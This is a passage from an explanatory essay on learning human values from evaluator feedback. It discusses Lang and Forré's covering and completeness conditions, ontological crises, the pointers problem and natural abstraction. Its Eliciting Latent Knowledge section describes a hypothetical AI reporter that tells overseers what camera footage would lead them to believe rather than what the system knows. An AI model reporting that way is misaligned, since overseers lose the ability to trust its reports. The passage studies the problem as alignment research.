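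Lang and Forré prove when feedback is sufficient for this kind of correction. If the observer's weights could be anything, it must be possible to form every combination of features that can occur by adding, subtracting and rescaling the combinations she believes she has seen. She can therefore overlook some leaks, but if she never notices one, her feedback cannot reveal how much she minds them. Knowing something about her weights in advance can weaken this requirement.

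This still requires the observer to know which features she uses, which is seldom possible. Lang and Forré show that a richer model of the evaluator can be good enough if it meets two conditions:

- For any weights she might have on her own features, some weights in the richer model give the same true values and the same feedback.
- Any two sets of weights in the richer model that give the same feedback also give the same true values.

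They call the first condition *covering* and the second *completeness*. A model covers hers if the observer can calculate her features as weighted sums of the model's features, using the same weights for both what is true of a program and what she believes about it.

Suppose the reviewer thinks only of "security flaws" and dislikes them all equally, while the observer's model separates password leaks from missing checks on user input. Adding the two gives her single feature, so the richer model covers hers. But if she has noticed only password leaks, her feedback isn't sufficient to show how she feels about missing checks. An observer who knew that she treated all flaws alike could apply the 8-point penalty to missing checks too, but the richer model allows for the possibility that she feels differently about them. Once she has noticed a missing check and rated the program that contains it,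 her feedback is sufficient again. A richer model is less likely to lack a feature she uses, but it may need more varied feedback.

The model must also correctly represent what the evaluator overlooks. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model, and imitating the evaluator's beliefs by telling that model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this part of the proposal speculative. An earlier version may not miss the same things as a tired code reviewer. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how well either method would work.

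### Values that the machine's model has no place for

Covering fails if no weighted sum of the machine's features matches something the person cares about. Several writers have argued that this could happen even if the machine has a more accurate model of the world than people do.

Peter de Blanc described one version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A machine's goal refers to states in its model of the world. If the machine replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those states, and the goal no longer determines what to pursue. De Blanc proposed looking for a mapping between the two models that preserves, as far as possible, how one state leads to another. The machine could then use the mapping to carry its goal over to the new model.

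In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth applies a similar argument to human values. People care about things in their own models of the world that they can't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. A machine might use a model of nerve cells, in which nothing is labelled "happy", to predict everything the friend says and does. Even a complete list of the person's values wouldn't help this machine unless it could work out what the words on the list refer to. Some of the words may refer to things that an accurate model of the world doesn't contain, such as an ancestor's spirit for whom someone leaves out food.

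*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, considers a machine that has the relevant knowledge but may not report it. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can check on the diamond only through a camera, which a thief might fool. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the system's knowledge, but they can reward it for correct answers only in cases where they know the truth. This would reward a reporter that says whether the diamond is there, but also one that says what a person would conclude from the video, because their answers differ only when the video misleads people.

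The same difficulty arises with Alice's walk, where two explanations fit all the available behaviour. Lang and Forré's approach uses both kinds of answer. The observer needs a description of what happened to work out what the evaluator's values imply, and a description of what she believes to interpret her feedback. The approach fails if the observer confuses the two.

### Do capable learners arrive at the same categories?

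Wentworth is also a leading proponent of a more hopeful view, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. For example, a thrown ball's position, speed and spin help predict where it will land, but the arrangement of its molecules does not. Any learner with limited capacity has reason to keep such summaries and drop the rest, so people and machines should end up with many of the same ones.

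*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, reports that more capable vision models are more alike in which images they treat as similar, and that better language models are more like vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging because they all learn from the same world.

The odd-one-out results count against a strong version of this view. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained in different ways organised images differently, and that they became much more alike after retraining on human-like judgements. Learning to recognise objects had not been enough for them to relate broad categories as people do. In Wynn and colleagues' study, GPT-4's similarity judgements were slightly closer to people's than the newer GPT-4o's were (0.40 against 0.36), although a single comparison like this is weak evidence.

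Despite these results, the machines may have had human categories. The teacher model came close to the maximum possible agreement after a linear transformation, which can only reweight and recombine what a model already represents. The model must therefore have contained the information that people use, even though its own similarities didn't reflect it. This supports Lang and Forré's hope that the observer can obtain human features as weighted sums of a machine's features. It also suggests that, for familiar objects, people and machines differ more in how much weight they give each category than in which categories they have.

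This is only limited evidence that capable learners converge on their own. The teacher had learned from images paired with text, and many of the other models had learned from images with category labels, so people had already supplied many of the categories. A better test would use a model that had learned from video or sensor data without any human descriptions.

The evidence also comes from the easiest cases for translation. Everyone can see that a photograph shows a cat, and people have a word for it. The arguments about missing categories concern things that people can't check, or concepts that a better theory might replace. Code review would allow a more relevant experiment. Researchers could learn a linear translation from a model's internal activity to "security flaw" using only flaws that ordinary reviewers had noticed, then test it on flaws that those reviewers had missed but specialists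 had confirmed. If the translation found the missed flaws, it would be tracking the flaws themselves. If it found only flaws that ordinary reviewers would notice, it would be tracking the reviewers' judgment, like the Alignment Research Center's second reporter.
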